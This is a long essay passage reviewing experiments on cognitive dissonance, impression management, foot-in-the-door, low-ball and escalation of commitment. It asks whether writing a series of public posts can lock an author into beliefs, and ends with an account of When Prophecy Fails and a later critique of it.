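| Group | How enjoyable were the tasks? | Would you take part in a similar experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.45 | −0.62 |
| Paid $1 | +1.35 | +1.20 |
| Paid $20 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

On enjoyment, the one-dollar group differed significantly from both other groups, by about 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations. The gaps on the second question were just as wide, but the answers varied more and the differences weren't significant at the usual 5% level.

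Festinger and Carlsmith expected the smaller payment to have the larger effect. They treated the total dissonance as depending on

D / (D + C)

where D is the sum of everything that conflicts with what a person said, and C is the sum of everything that supports having said it. Suppose that the student's knowledge that the tasks were boring counts for 6, and his wish to help the experimenter counts for 2. If a dollar adds 1 to C, the ratio is 6/9, or about 0.67. If twenty dollars adds 12, it falls to 6/20, or 0.3. These numbers are invented, but they show why a good excuse should leave a person with less need to change his mind.

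Extra effort doesn't seem to explain the result. The students in the one-dollar group could have persuaded themselves by trying harder to be convincing, so the experimenters secretly recorded the conversations, and two raters who didn't know the payments scored them. The twenty-dollar group scored slightly higher on every measure.

A bigger worry is that Festinger and Carlsmith left out 11 students, seven from the one-dollar group and four from the twenty-dollar group. Some had become suspicious or refused the money, and two had told the woman that the experiment was really boring. Students who refuse to lie about a dull task seem especially unlikely to decide later that it was fun. If all 11 had rated the tasks as the control group did, including them would have narrowed the gap between the two paid groups from 1.4 points to 1.0.

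### The same ratings without a change of mind

According to the impression-management account, the students still thought the tasks were dull. A person who lies to a stranger for a dollar looks bad, but he looks better if he appears to have meant it. Someone who lied for twenty dollars has an excuse that most people would understand, so he can be frank about the tasks. Both accounts therefore predict higher ratings from the one-dollar group.

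Festinger and Carlsmith took some care to get honest answers. In the first week of the course, the instructor announced that the psychology department would interview participants to improve its experiments, and urged them to be frank. A student who believed this had no obvious reason to keep up a lie in front of the interviewer. But the interview took place in person, and the experimenter walked the student there. The student had also signed a receipt for the money and left his phone number in case the experimenter needed him again. He could easily have assumed that the experimenter and the interviewer would discuss what he said.

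### Speaking to a person or writing anonymously

In *Studies in Forced Compliance* (1966), Carlsmith, Barry Collins and Robert Helmreich varied how much they paid participants to say that a dull task was interesting. Some told another person face to face, while others made the case in an anonymous essay. The face-to-face results repeated the 1959 pattern, with the worst-paid participants rating the task most favorably. Among the essay writers, better-paid participants gave the more favorable ratings.

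This looks like good evidence for impression management, since the original pattern disappeared when nobody could connect the writer to the statement. Dissonance theorists can reply that the experiment also left writers with much less inner conflict to resolve, because an anonymous essayist can regard the essay as an exercise, while a person who speaks face to face has misled someone.

The reversal is also hard to explain with the simple impression-management account, which gives anonymous writers no reason to report a changed attitude, let alone a larger change for more money. Perhaps the better-paid writers put more thought into their essays and found their own arguments persuasive. If so, the researcher with the notebook might become more confident in her plan by writing out the case for it, even though she feels no pressure to be consistent with it.

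### A fake lie detector

Gerald Gaes, Robert Kalle and James Tedeschi (1978) tried to discourage false reports directly. Their participants wrote essays against their own views. Some then reported their attitudes on an ordinary questionnaire, while others reported them with electrodes attached to a machine that they were falsely told could detect their true attitudes. This technique, called the bogus pipeline, relies on people preferring to tell the truth when they expect a machine to expose a lie. Attitudes reported on the questionnaire moved toward the essays, but attitudes reported on the machine didn't. Gaes and colleagues concluded that the usual attitude change was a pretense.

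The best reply is that the machine may have prevented a real change of attitude. People who can blame the discomfort of dissonance on something else, such as electrodes, no longer need to change their minds to relieve it. Croyle and Cooper (1983) found a large change of attitude in their first experiment, after people wrote against their own views. They found no such change in their second, which attached participants to a device that recorded physical arousal, and they suggested that participants had blamed their arousal on the device.

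An explanation offered after a disappointing result deserves some suspicion, but this one can be tested. If the machine's strangeness gets in the way, people who have had time to get used to it should change their attitudes after all. Stults, Messé and Kerr tested this in 1984. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) cites the 1984 study as one of several in which attitudes still changed when people were familiar with the source of discomfort or doubted that it was to blame.

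Another problem is that a participant might not know which attitude the machine would detect. If she has opposed a policy for years and warmed to it slightly in the past ten minutes, the safer answer is her old view. Using the machine could then hide a small but genuine change.

Both sides relied on small experiments. Sleegers and colleagues compiled the sample sizes of 104 studies in which people wrote essays against their own views. The list includes five experiments from 1984 to 1986 by Tedeschi's group and by Baumeister and Tice, who also studied self-presentation. These averaged between 10 and about 12 people per condition. Like Deutsch and Gerard's line experiment, a study of that size could easily miss a real effect, so finding no attitude change on the lie detector would prove little.

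### A sentence thrown away

Harmon-Jones, Brehm and colleagues (1996), in *Evidence That the Production of Aversive Consequences Is Not Necessary*, had participants drink something pleasant or unpleasant, write a sentence saying they liked it, throw the paper away, and then rate the drink. Participants had either high or low choice about writing the sentence. Among those who had the unpleasant drink, people with more choice said they liked it more. A second experiment found the same effect with a different statement and a different way of varying choice. A third found increased physical arousal, which self-perception theory doesn't predict.

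As with the erasable pad in Deutsch and Gerard's line experiment, nothing remains for anyone to read. Writing a single sentence about a drink also gives people little chance to think up arguments, so self-persuasion is a less likely explanation than it is for an essay. If the result holds, even a private statement with no consequences can change what people think.

The study mainly challenged a version of dissonance theory in which people feel dissonance only if they believe their behavior has caused some harm. A discarded sentence harms nobody, so the result counts against that version. If a harmless private sentence is enough to create dissonance, it is also harder to defend dissonance theory against the 1966 experiment by arguing that the anonymous essays failed to create dissonance because they harmed nobody.

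A defender of impression management could point out that the experimenters knew roughly what each participant had written, even though the paper was thrown away, because they had asked for a sentence praising the drink. A participant who wanted to look consistent to them still had a reason to give a matching rating. The theory's broader version, which allows for imagined audiences, could explain the result even if nobody knew about the sentence.

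The second and third experiments were also tiny, with 20 and 22 participants. In a later paper (2000), Harmon-Jones reported two experiments, with 20 and 52 participants, in which people who freely chose to write a statement with no bad consequences felt worse than people who were following instructions. The bad feeling eased once their attitudes had changed. Much of this evidence comes from comparing people who were given more choice with people who were given less, and the largest test of that comparison later failed to find the predicted difference.

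### The replication in 39 laboratories

Festinger's original theory was broad, but Jack Brehm, Arthur Cohen, Joel Cooper and others came to treat free choice as essential to this kind of attitude change. So experimenters stopped varying the payment and began varying how free people felt to refuse. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this later method.

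They based their study on Croyle and Cooper's first experiment, in which 30 students wrote about banning alcohol on campus. The original effect was 2.4 standard deviations, which would mean the average student who freely wrote in favor of the ban changed their opinion more than about 99% of students in the comparison groups did. With only ten students per group, that figure was almost certainly too high.

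For the replication, 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students. Reviewers approved the design and main analyses before data collection began. In most laboratories, the students read that their university was considering a substantial increase in tuition fees and that a committee wanted arguments about it. The experimenters randomly assigned them to three groups:

- The high-choice group wrote arguments for the increase. The experimenter reminded them that taking part was completely voluntary, asked whether they were willing and had them sign a form.
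- The low-choice group wrote the same kind of arguments, but the experimenter simply told them to begin.
- The neutral group had a high degree of choice and suggested other policies for future committees to consider.

Everyone had up to five minutes to write and then rated their agreement with the tuition increase from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). All but two of the laboratories had also asked for this rating in an earlier survey, usually about two weeks before. After exclusions, the analysis of final attitudes included 3,822 students and the analysis of attitude change included 2,724.

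| Average rating | For the increase, high choice | For the increase, low choice | Neutral essay, high choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Final attitude to the increase (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

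The effect of choice failed to replicate. The high-choice group felt much freer to refuse but ended up with practically the same attitude as the low-choice group. The difference was −0.03 standard deviations for final attitudes and 0.02 for attitude change. The 95% confidence intervals rule out an advantage for high choice of more than about 0.11, whereas two earlier meta-analyses had estimated the method's average effect at 0.51 and 0.81.

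Writing the essay still affected attitudes. The high-choice group's final attitude was 0.26 standard deviations more favorable to the increase than the neutral group's, and its change in attitude was 0.31 standard deviations more favorable. The low-choice group's averages were almost the same as the high-choice group's. These results barely changed when Vaidis and colleagues excluded students who hadn't followed the essay instructions, or when they averaged four questions about the policy instead of using one. They also found no significant variation between laboratories.

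The effect was small in practical terms. Students who wrote for the increase moved by about one point, but those who wrote about something else moved by nearly half a point, so arguing for the increase accounts for only about half of their shift. The students also remained firmly against paying more. If the researcher's fourth post affected her in the same way, it would make her somewhat more favorable to the plan but wouldn't turn a skeptic into an advocate.

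The replication didn't compare public essays with anonymous ones, so it can't directly show whether the students had changed their minds or were only protecting their image. The choice result is hard to explain under dissonance theory, but also under the impression-management account and self-perception theory. On the impression-management account, people need to justify only what they appear to have chosen. Under self-perception theory, someone ordered to write an essay learns little about her own views from writing it.

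Self-persuasion fits the result more easily. A student who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find some of them convincing, whether or not she felt free to refuse. The debaters in Schwardmann and colleagues' study hadn't chosen their sides either, and their views still moved toward the side they argued.

Sleegers was more inclined to credit dissonance, saying in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that the essay's effect tends to support the theory's core idea. As the theory predicts, students who argued for the increase felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the neutral group. But arguing against your own interests could feel unpleasant without that feeling changing your mind. Within the high-choice group, students who felt worse ended up less favorable to the increase. Those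 who opposed it most may have disliked the task most and been hardest to persuade. Alternatively, other students may have relieved their discomfort by changing their attitude before they reported how they felt. The study wasn't designed to distinguish these possibilities.

A further experiment could have some students argue for the increase and others list the reasons its supporters would give. Both groups would have to think of similar arguments, but only the first would present them as their own. If both groups' attitudes changed equally, consistency would explain little of the change.

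### The dispute over the result

Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones argued in a commentary that the low-choice group had too much choice. These students rated their choice at 4.44 on average, near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt responsible enough for their essays to experience dissonance too. That would explain why the groups were similar.

Sleegers and colleagues checked this objection against 61 earlier studies that reported how free people had felt. Their low-choice group felt freer than the low-choice groups in most of those studies. But in nine of them, the low-choice group had felt freer still, and researchers had interpreted the results as support for dissonance theory. A critic can't easily dismiss the replication on these grounds while still accepting those nine studies.

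Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, instead reanalyzed the data using the students' own ratings of their freedom. Among students who had argued for the increase, only those who reported high freedom changed their attitudes to match their essays. Pauer and colleagues concluded that choice does matter, provided people perceive it.

This finding is weaker than the original comparison because the researchers didn't randomly assign the students' feelings. As Sleegers and colleagues point out, a student who strongly opposes higher fees may both feel less free while writing in favor of them and be less likely to change her mind. The reanalysis also found the opposite relationship in the neutral group, and it isn't clear why dissonance theory would predict that.

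The two criticisms are hard to combine. If attitudes change more with every increase in perceived freedom, the high-choice group should have changed more, because the experimenters had raised its average perceived freedom by two points. If moderate freedom is enough for the full effect, the groups should look alike, but then it is harder to explain why students who reported the most freedom changed more than the rest. A threshold in the middle could explain part of both findings, though nobody had specified one before seeing the data.

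Other objections concerned the circumstances of the study. The two Harmon-Joneses suggested that the pandemic or a nervous experimenter had given students something else to blame for their discomfort, that the essays were too long, and that an unrelated task at the beginning had weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues replied that if dissonance caused the essay's effect, a distraction strong enough to prevent dissonance should have prevented that effect too. They also asked when dissonance could ever affect people in daily life if a short task beforehand could remove it.

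The preprint *Was this Registered Report pilot tested* criticizes the replication for not mentioning any pilot or pretest. This is only partly right. Vaidis and colleagues pretested 15 possible essay topics, but that couldn't show whether the instructions about choice would work. The students' ratings later showed that the instructions strongly affected how free they felt, though critics can still argue that the low-choice group felt too free.

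In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a post carried by QOSHE, Eddie Harmon-Jones asks why anyone would replicate a 1983 paper in which only one of the two experiments found the expected change of attitude. The question is fair, but the experiment that failed was the one with the recording device, and Croyle and Cooper explained the failure in a way that dissonance theorists have often used elsewhere. If their explanation is right, the failure was no reason to avoid replicating the experiment without the device, but if it is wrong, dissonance theorists lose one of their main replies to the fake lie detector experiments.

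Sleegers and colleagues agree that their study doesn't disprove dissonance theory, since it tested only one method. They are more concerned about the rest of the evidence for that method. The older studies they compiled averaged fewer than 17 people per condition, and none was preregistered. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43 standard deviations, a typical size in social psychology, an experiment needs 86 people in each of two groups, and none of the older studies had that many.

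Critics may still show that choice matters under conditions nobody has identified. For now, the essay effect is much better supported than the choice effect, so an author whose employer told her to finish the series might persuade herself about as much as if she had volunteered.

### Putting more into a failing choice

People can also stay consistent by spending money. In an experiment that the organizational psychologist Barry Staw published in 1976, business students played an executive dividing a company's research funds. Some chose which of two divisions to support, while others learned that a previous executive had chosen. They then learned how the division had performed and decided how much more to give it. The students gave the most to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

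Staw explained the result as self-justification. Giving up on the division would mean admitting a mistake, while investing more might still prove the original choice right. The researcher is in a similar position if she spends another year on the plan because she proposed it.

Staw found the extra investment mainly after the chosen division had failed. Students who chose a division presumably saw promise in it, and could reasonably be slower to give up on it than students who had inherited the decision. That may explain part of the result, but it should also have led students to favor their chosen division when it was doing well.

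The experiment doesn't show whom the students were trying to satisfy, because people can invest more to justify a decision to themselves or to others who know about it. Fox and Staw's later finding about insecure decision makers with a skeptical board suggests that concern for appearances contributes, but neither study rules out an inner motive as well.

*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw's results. This is a reason to be cautious about treating personal responsibility as a reliable cause of overinvestment.

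### What a change of audience could do

If the pressure on the researcher is mainly inner, moving to a pseudonymous account where nobody knows about her series wouldn't help, because she would still believe in the plan and defend it. A confidential survey wouldn't help either, since the pressure would have affected her honest opinion. She would need something that changed how she thought about the plan, such as a serious attempt to write the case against it.

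If the pressure is mainly social, her private confidence may still be 44% while her posts suggest 70%. She might admit this to a friend, and she would give her real view in a confidential survey. If she took a new job among people who had never read the series, she might feel free to act on that view. Her readers would still have the wrong impression until she corrected it in public, but nobody would need to persuade her that the plan was in doubt.

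The experiments don't show how much of the pressure comes from inner discomfort and how much from concern for appearances. The essay effect is the best-supported result, and if it comes from thinking up arguments, anonymity shouldn't remove it. The evidence for pretense comes mostly from older experiments whose results have other possible explanations, but the large replication doesn't rule pretense out.

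One kind of pressure could also turn into the other. The researcher might write her fourth post only to avoid embarrassment. To write it she would have to think of new reasons why the plan could work, and by the eighth post she might have come to believe them. She would then answer 44% in a confidential survey in the week of the comment, but might answer 60% again in the same survey after the last post.

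## Foot-in-the-door experiments and the comparison with a series of posts

The researcher's early posts could also make her more willing to write bolder ones later. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied a similar effect called foot-in-the-door, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one later. A series of posts looks a lot like a series of growing requests, and the LessWrong essay *Cached Selves* draws on these experiments to warn people about what they say in public. But most of the experiments are about doing favors for strangers, so whether they apply to posts depends on exactly what they measured.

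### The household inventory and the yard sign

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported the original experiments in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). In the first, a man from the "California Consumers' Group" telephoned women in Palo Alto. He asked some of them to answer a few questions about household soaps, and questioned those who agreed. He asked others the same thing, but told those who agreed that he was only lining up respondents for now. He told a third group only about the organization and its survey. Three days later, all three groups, and a fourth that had received no earlier call, were asked a much larger favor, which was to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to count and classify their household products.

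| First call | Agreed to the household inventory |
|---|---|
| Request to answer questions, then the questions | 52.8% |
| Request to answer questions, but no questions | 33.3% |
| Description of the group and its survey | 27.8% |
| None | 22.2% |

Each group had 36 women. It isn't clear that saying yes was enough to produce the effect, since the second group differed from the last by only four women (12 against 8). Most of the increase appeared when the women had also answered the questions.

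Only about two-thirds of the women in this experiment granted the small request, according to Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a blog post that checks the popular version against the original paper. Retellings often suggest that nearly everyone did. None of the women who refused the small request later accepted the large one, but Freedman and Fraser rightly counted them in the results. Women who agree to help a stranger on the telephone are probably more obliging than average, so comparing only those women with the last group would have exaggerated the effect.

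In the second experiment, the famous one, researchers went to homes in Palo Alto and asked residents either to display a three-inch sign in a window or to sign a petition. Each sign or petition was about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, different researchers, who didn't know what each resident had heard before, asked to put a huge, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign in the front yard. It would stay for seven to ten days and hide much of the house.

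| First request | Residents | Agreed to the huge sign |
|---|---|---|
| Small safe-driving sign | 25 | 76.0% |
| Safe-driving petition | 23 | 47.8% |
| Small "Keep California Beautiful" sign | 21 | 47.6% |
| "Keep California Beautiful" petition | 19 | 47.4% |
| None | 24 | 16.7% |

The gap between the 76% group and the other three groups amounts to about seven residents. Freedman and Fraser also randomly assigned whole blocks, not individual homes, to each request, so differences between neighborhoods may explain some of the gap.

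The other three groups are more interesting for an author. People the researchers had asked to sign a petition about California's beauty, whether or not they signed, were about three times as likely to accept a road safety sign as people who had no earlier visitor. A stronger belief in road safety can't easily explain this, because the first visitor hadn't mentioned road safety. They seem to have become more willing to help with public causes in general.

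The results also allow a rough check on whether publicity matters. Neighbors can see a sign in a window, but the person collecting signatures soon takes a petition away. On the beauty issue, people offered the sign and people offered the petition later agreed to the huge sign at almost the same rate. On the driving issue, the small sign had a larger effect than the petition, but it was also more like the later request. The comparison is crude because Freedman and Fraser's figures include residents who refused the small request, and because every resident had at least the visitor as an audience.

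### Smaller effects in later studies

Later researchers usually found a much weaker effect. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, pooled many experiments and found a correlation of 0.17 between getting a small first request and agreeing to the large one, even under the best conditions. On the same scale, the correlation is about 0.32 for the household inventory and about 0.59 for the huge sign when the small safe-driving sign came first.

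If 22% of people would agree to a request anyway, a correlation of 0.17 means that about 38% would agree after a smaller request. In Freedman and Fraser's household experiment, 53% did. Macmillan's *Compliance*, a textbook chapter, says that the technique "often doubles or even triples" agreement. With a correlation of 0.17, it would double agreement only for requests that at most about one person in seven would otherwise accept.

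Dillard and colleagues found that the effect needed a topic that was good for other people or for society, and that it depended on whether people received an incentive for the first request. Miron Zuckerman, Michele Lazzaro and Diane Waldgeir (1979) tested the influence of payment by asking people for a 25-minute telephone interview. Among people with no earlier interview, 45% agreed. Among those who had already given a five-minute interview, 64% agreed if they had done it for nothing, but only 33% if they had been paid $1.50. Kiesler and Sakumura's better-paid participants were likewise less attached to a view they had acted on. Jerry Burger's 1999 review also found a weaker effect when people received a reward.

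The foot-in-the-door technique can backfire if the larger request comes too soon. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) varied whether the larger request came immediately or two days later, and whether the same person made it. When the same person made it immediately, participants agreed less often than people who heard only the larger request. In every other condition, they agreed more often. Participants who were asked again immediately by the same person may have felt that they had done their share, or that the requester was taking advantage of them.

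The effect of a first request depends partly on whether it is small enough for people to accept. In the field experiment *To comply or not comply*, researchers first asked people to answer either eight survey questions, which nearly anyone would agree to, or 50, which nearly everyone would refuse. A different organization then asked them to answer 30. About 52% of the people first asked to answer eight questions agreed, and those first asked to answer 50 were less willing. If small early claims make an author bolder, deciding early not to claim something might make her more cautious about it later.

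Some people also seem more susceptible than others. Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) measured how much people value being consistent, then tried the technique on them. Among those who valued it highly, a small first request raised agreement from 50% to 66%. Among the rest, agreement was 71% without the first request and 68% with it. The 16-point rise is about what this explanation predicts, but with about 50 people in each group, it could be due to chance. In *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, Burger and Guadagno (2003) asked students to sign a letter about aid for the homeless and, a few days later, to help with a food drive. They found the usual effect among students with a clear idea of who they were.

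The best-known exact replication of the household experiment produced mixed results. In *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020) describe running it in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. In 2003, the small request increased agreement in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013, it made no significant difference in either country. People had also become less willing to comply over the decade.

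This doesn't show that the effect has disappeared. As the Macmillan Learning post suggests, few people would now let half a dozen unknown men search their home because of a telephone call. If almost everyone refuses regardless, a small first request can't make much difference. The same request can mean something different to people now, so a test with a more ordinary favor would tell us more. But Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski also report that nobody has matched the size of Freedman and Fraser's original effects, which is a good reason not to rely on the 76%.

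### The requests in between

Freedman and Fraser suggested that someone who grants a small request may come to see herself as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing". This is Bem's self-perception theory applied to favors. Macmillan's *Effects of Others' Requests*, another textbook chapter, draws on Burger's review to add that the first request may instead create trust in the person asking, or commitment to a product or cause.

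The psychologist Dariusz Dolinski objects to the self-perception account. In *People in a freezer* (2009), he points out that people go on with their ordinary lives between the two requests, and others keep asking them for things. He had 12 students keep a diary of every request they received over four days, and another 12 text him each time they received one, over three days. The first group averaged 9.3 requests a day and granted 76% of them. The second averaged 11.8 and granted 62%.

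An earlier meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues (1983) found that experimenters waited an average of 4.4 days between requests. At the rates in Dolinski's studies, a participant would receive about 40 to 50 other requests in that time and refuse about 10 to 20 of them. Over the two weeks of the yard sign experiment, she would receive well over 100. If she concluded from granting one request that she was a helpful person, she should conclude from refusing the next that she wasn't. Dolinski thinks it absurd that people would change their opinion of themselves several times a day, especially as other research has found that self-images are stable.

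His samples were very small, and students at one Polish university may get more requests than most people, but even half as many requests would raise the same problem. A defender could say that people learn only from requests that resemble each other, but Dolinski replies that Freedman and Fraser found a strong effect even when the two requests had little in common.

Researchers have also measured self-image directly, with inconsistent results. Burger and Caldwell (2003) found that people who had written a short statement in support of the homeless rated themselves as more altruistic, and that these ratings predicted whether they later agreed to a larger request. Gorassini and Olson (1995) found that both self-image and agreement rose after a small request, but that people who had come to see themselves as more helpful were no more likely to agree than people who had received no first request.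 Gamian-Wilk (2017), in *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, still defends a role for self-perception, and presents data suggesting that two foot-in-the-door techniques exist and work in different ways.

The dispute matters here because lock-in concerns what people believe. A woman who agrees to put a huge sign in her yard has changed what she is willing to do, but she may have no new belief about road safety or even about herself.

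### Raising the price after people agree

In another sales technique, the low-ball, a person agrees to something and then learns that the terms are worse. A car dealer might settle on a price and then claim that the owner would lose money unless the buyer paid another $500. *The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) combined 19 comparisons. Of the people who had first agreed to the better terms, 53.7% accepted the worse ones, compared with 32.6% of those who heard only the worse terms. Burger and Caputo searched only for published studies, so including unpublished failures might reduce the difference.

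Burger and Cornelius (2003) ran two experiments to test whether the low-ball technique requires people to say yes out loud. The ordinary low-ball raised agreement from 15.7% to 39.7% in one experiment and from 42.0% to 77.6% in the other. But participants who were interrupted before they could reply to the first offer accepted the worse offer that followed significantly less often than those who had agreed aloud.

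This result fits the view that a commitment has to be public, since you won't look cheap or insincere for backing out if nobody has heard you agree. But Burger and Caputo observe that it fits two other explanations equally well, because speaking aloud could also strengthen a person's commitment to the action or to the person asking. Some of the people whom the experimenters interrupted may also have been about to say no. Even if they had all decided to accept, the experiments would be comparing people who only thought yes with people who said it to somebody. The experiments have no equivalent of the researcher with the notebook, such as participants who ticked a box on a card that they believed nobody would read.

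The low-ball effect appears to depend partly on an obligation to a particular person. In two experiments by Burger and Petty (1981), the effect shrank or disappeared when somebody new announced the higher price. Foot-in-the-door, by contrast, can work when a stranger makes the second request.

The low-ball also seems to work only when the increase is small. Wang, Brownstein and Katzev (1989) asked people to give $2 to the American Cancer Society, either all at once or by agreeing to a smaller sum and then adding to it. About 26% of those asked directly gave $2, compared with about 41% of those first asked for $1.50, 19% of those first asked for $1 and 11% of those first asked for 50 cents. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Similarly, when Burger and Caputo pooled five comparisons with large increases, the low-ball groups agreed slightly less often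 than the control groups, though the difference was not statistically significant.

An author who announces a series in advance is in something like the low-ball situation. If her first post promises seven more, she has agreed to write them before she knows how hard they will be. When the commenter attacks her assumption, the series becomes harder to finish, because she must now either repair the argument or defend something she doubts. She might carry on because she said she would. Based on the evidence about new requesters, she should feel this pressure most strongly toward readers who saw her make the promise. If the objection is serious enough, it may resemble the jump from 50 cents to $2, and she may abandon the series more readily than she would over a minor objection.

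### Five posts, from a definition to a program for the field

Escalation is easier to see in a shorter series. Imagine another author who thinks people should be able to check each step in an AI system's plan. He publishes five posts, each relying on the ones before it. The percentages are his honest estimates before he starts writing.

| Post | Claim | What it adds | Chance it is true if the earlier claims are | Chance that all the claims so far are true |
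|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call a step "checkable" if a person can judge it without trusting the system | A definition | (nothing to be true or false) | (none yet) |
| 2 | Many known failures began at a step that nobody could check | A claim about past cases | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | Training systems to use only checkable steps would prevent most of those failures | A remedy | 70% | 56% |
| 4 | The remedy would still work on far more capable systems | A prediction that nobody can test yet | 60% | 34% |
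| 5 | The field should organize its research around checkable steps | A judgment that this agenda beats the alternatives | 50% | 17% |

No post is much bolder than the one before it, and a reader who accepts the fourth could reasonably give the fifth a 50% chance of being right. But the author initially gave the whole argument only about a 17% chance. If he treats each post as settled once he has published it, he will put the last claim at 50%, about three times as high as he should, without any new evidence.

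He could also raise his estimate for good reasons. Suppose somebody trains a small model to use only checkable steps after the third post, and it avoids the failures. Suppose also that this result was three times as likely if the third post's claim is true as if it is false. His estimate for that claim should rise from 70% to about 88%. If his other estimates stay the same, the chance that all the claims are right rises from about 17% to 21%. A successful experiment justifies more confidence in the series, but only a little more in its last post, because it provides no evidence about much more capable systems or rival agendas.

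So the growth of the claims from post to post is not evidence of consistency pressure, because any argument that moves from definitions to a recommendation grows this way, even a sound one. To identify that pressure, we would need to know what the author thought before each post, what he learned between posts, and whether what he learned justified the change in his views.

### What the comparison can support

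The series shares some features with the experiments. The author writes each post voluntarily, usually without a fee, and each step is small compared with the distance between the first post and the last. Dillard and colleagues found an effect for socially valuable causes, and making AI systems safe is such a cause. If a grant pays for the series, the result with the $1.50 payment suggests the author should feel less bound by the posts. But a researcher who applied for a grant to pursue his own idea might not think of the money as his reason for writing.

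Dolinski's objection applies less to a series of posts than to the original experiments. The women in Palo Alto had no reason to think about soap again before the second call, and other people's requests could easily have displaced the first one. But an author's posts stay online under his name. He links to them, answers comments on them and probably rereads them before writing the next. This regularly reminds him of whatever he learned about himself from writing the first post.

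But nobody asks the author for the next post the way the caller asked for the household inventory. An experimenter chooses the larger request beforehand and presents it to everyone, while the author decides what to claim next and could stop at the third post. Readers may partly fill the requester's role by asking what follows from his definition or saying they look forward to the rest. A funder who wants to know why the field should care would be a closer match.

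The experiments also didn't test the effect of criticism, since nobody argued against consumer surveys between the two calls. Forum authors often hear objections between posts. These could interrupt the escalation, or strengthen it if authors react like the women in Kiesler's petition study.

A small favor also differs from a post in that it gives a person hardly any reason to do a larger one. A woman who has answered questions about soap has learned at most that the caller was polite and that his organization seemed real, whereas an author's second post may contain the evidence that makes his third plausible. *Compliance in the foot-in-the-door technique as a function of issue similarity* comes a little closer to the author's situation because it combined a small request with a persuasive message. The request and the message had a cumulative effect when the small and large requests concerned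 the same issue. Each post in a series is both an act and an argument, so if the author becomes bolder, we can't tell from the series alone which was responsible.

The most serious difference is that the experiments measured what people agreed to do, not what they believed. If the results apply to the author, they suggest that writing four posts has made him more willing to write a fifth, more ambitious one. They give little reason to think he has become more confident that what he writes is true. Signing the petition about California's beauty made people more willing to help even an unrelated cause, so an author might become readier to make large public claims in general without growing more attached to this agenda.

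Even the effect on willingness is usually modest, and it failed to appear in three of the four attempts at direct replication. It also comes from two requests, not five, and we can't assume that each further step adds to the effect. The comparison can therefore reasonably suggest a hypothesis about serialized posts, and it gives an author reason to ask whether he would have made the claim in his fifth post if he had started with it. It is poor evidence that authors who write in series believe too much of what they say. The debating tournaments and the essay experiments are better evidence on that question because they measured opinions.

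Researchers could test the hypothesis by giving three groups the same evidence about an unfamiliar proposal. One group would write four short posts with steadily larger claims and publish each under their own names. A second group would write the same posts in private, and a third would only read them. Everyone would then confidentially estimate the probability that the largest claim is true, and say whether they would be willing to argue for it in public. If the writers were more willing than the readers to argue for the claim but no more confident in it, foot-in-the-door would be the right comparison. If the writers were also more confident, and those who had published were the most confident, this would suggest that publishing a series of posts can change what an author believes as well as what he is willing to argue next.

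## Records of people whose positions were already public

A participant who publishes four short posts for an experiment has little to lose by changing her mind. Outside the laboratory, people have lost jobs over what they said in public, or built careers on it, so the pressure to stay consistent could be much stronger. They may also face stronger evidence against their views, such as a predicted event that doesn't happen by the date they gave. But nobody randomly assigned these people to speak up, so the boldest may have had better reasons to be confident.

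### A flood that never came

The best-known record of this kind is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It is about Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. In 1954 she said they had told her that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a physician, and his wife Lillian. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe.

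Festinger and his colleagues predicted that members who had invested heavily in the belief and had fellow believers around them would try harder to spread it after it failed. Someone who has given up a career for a belief can't easily drop it, but she can reassure herself by winning converts. Laughead fitted the description, since Michigan State University had forced him out of his job for promoting Martin's teachings too aggressively.

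In the book's account, the group turned away most reporters before the predicted date. When no saucer came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members then contacted the press themselves. The book reports that Martin and the Laugheads kept their faith, and it attributes the end of the movement to legal trouble.

### Evidence from the researchers' own notes

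Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, checked this story against Festinger's papers, including a newly unsealed box of notes, and against 1950s UFO magazines.

The group had been recruiting for months before the prophecy failed. In August, Laughead sent more than 50 people a letter about the flood that also announced a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings. Festinger and his colleagues wrote that apparently none of the recipients had published it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of a magazine called *Roundhouse*, and a second letter in the October issue. Festinger and his colleagues also seem to have judged similar events differently. They presented Martin's 90-minute lecture to an Air Force sergeant on December 18 as a sign of new zeal, but earlier that month she had spent over an hour explaining the same ideas to a man selling cemetery plots.

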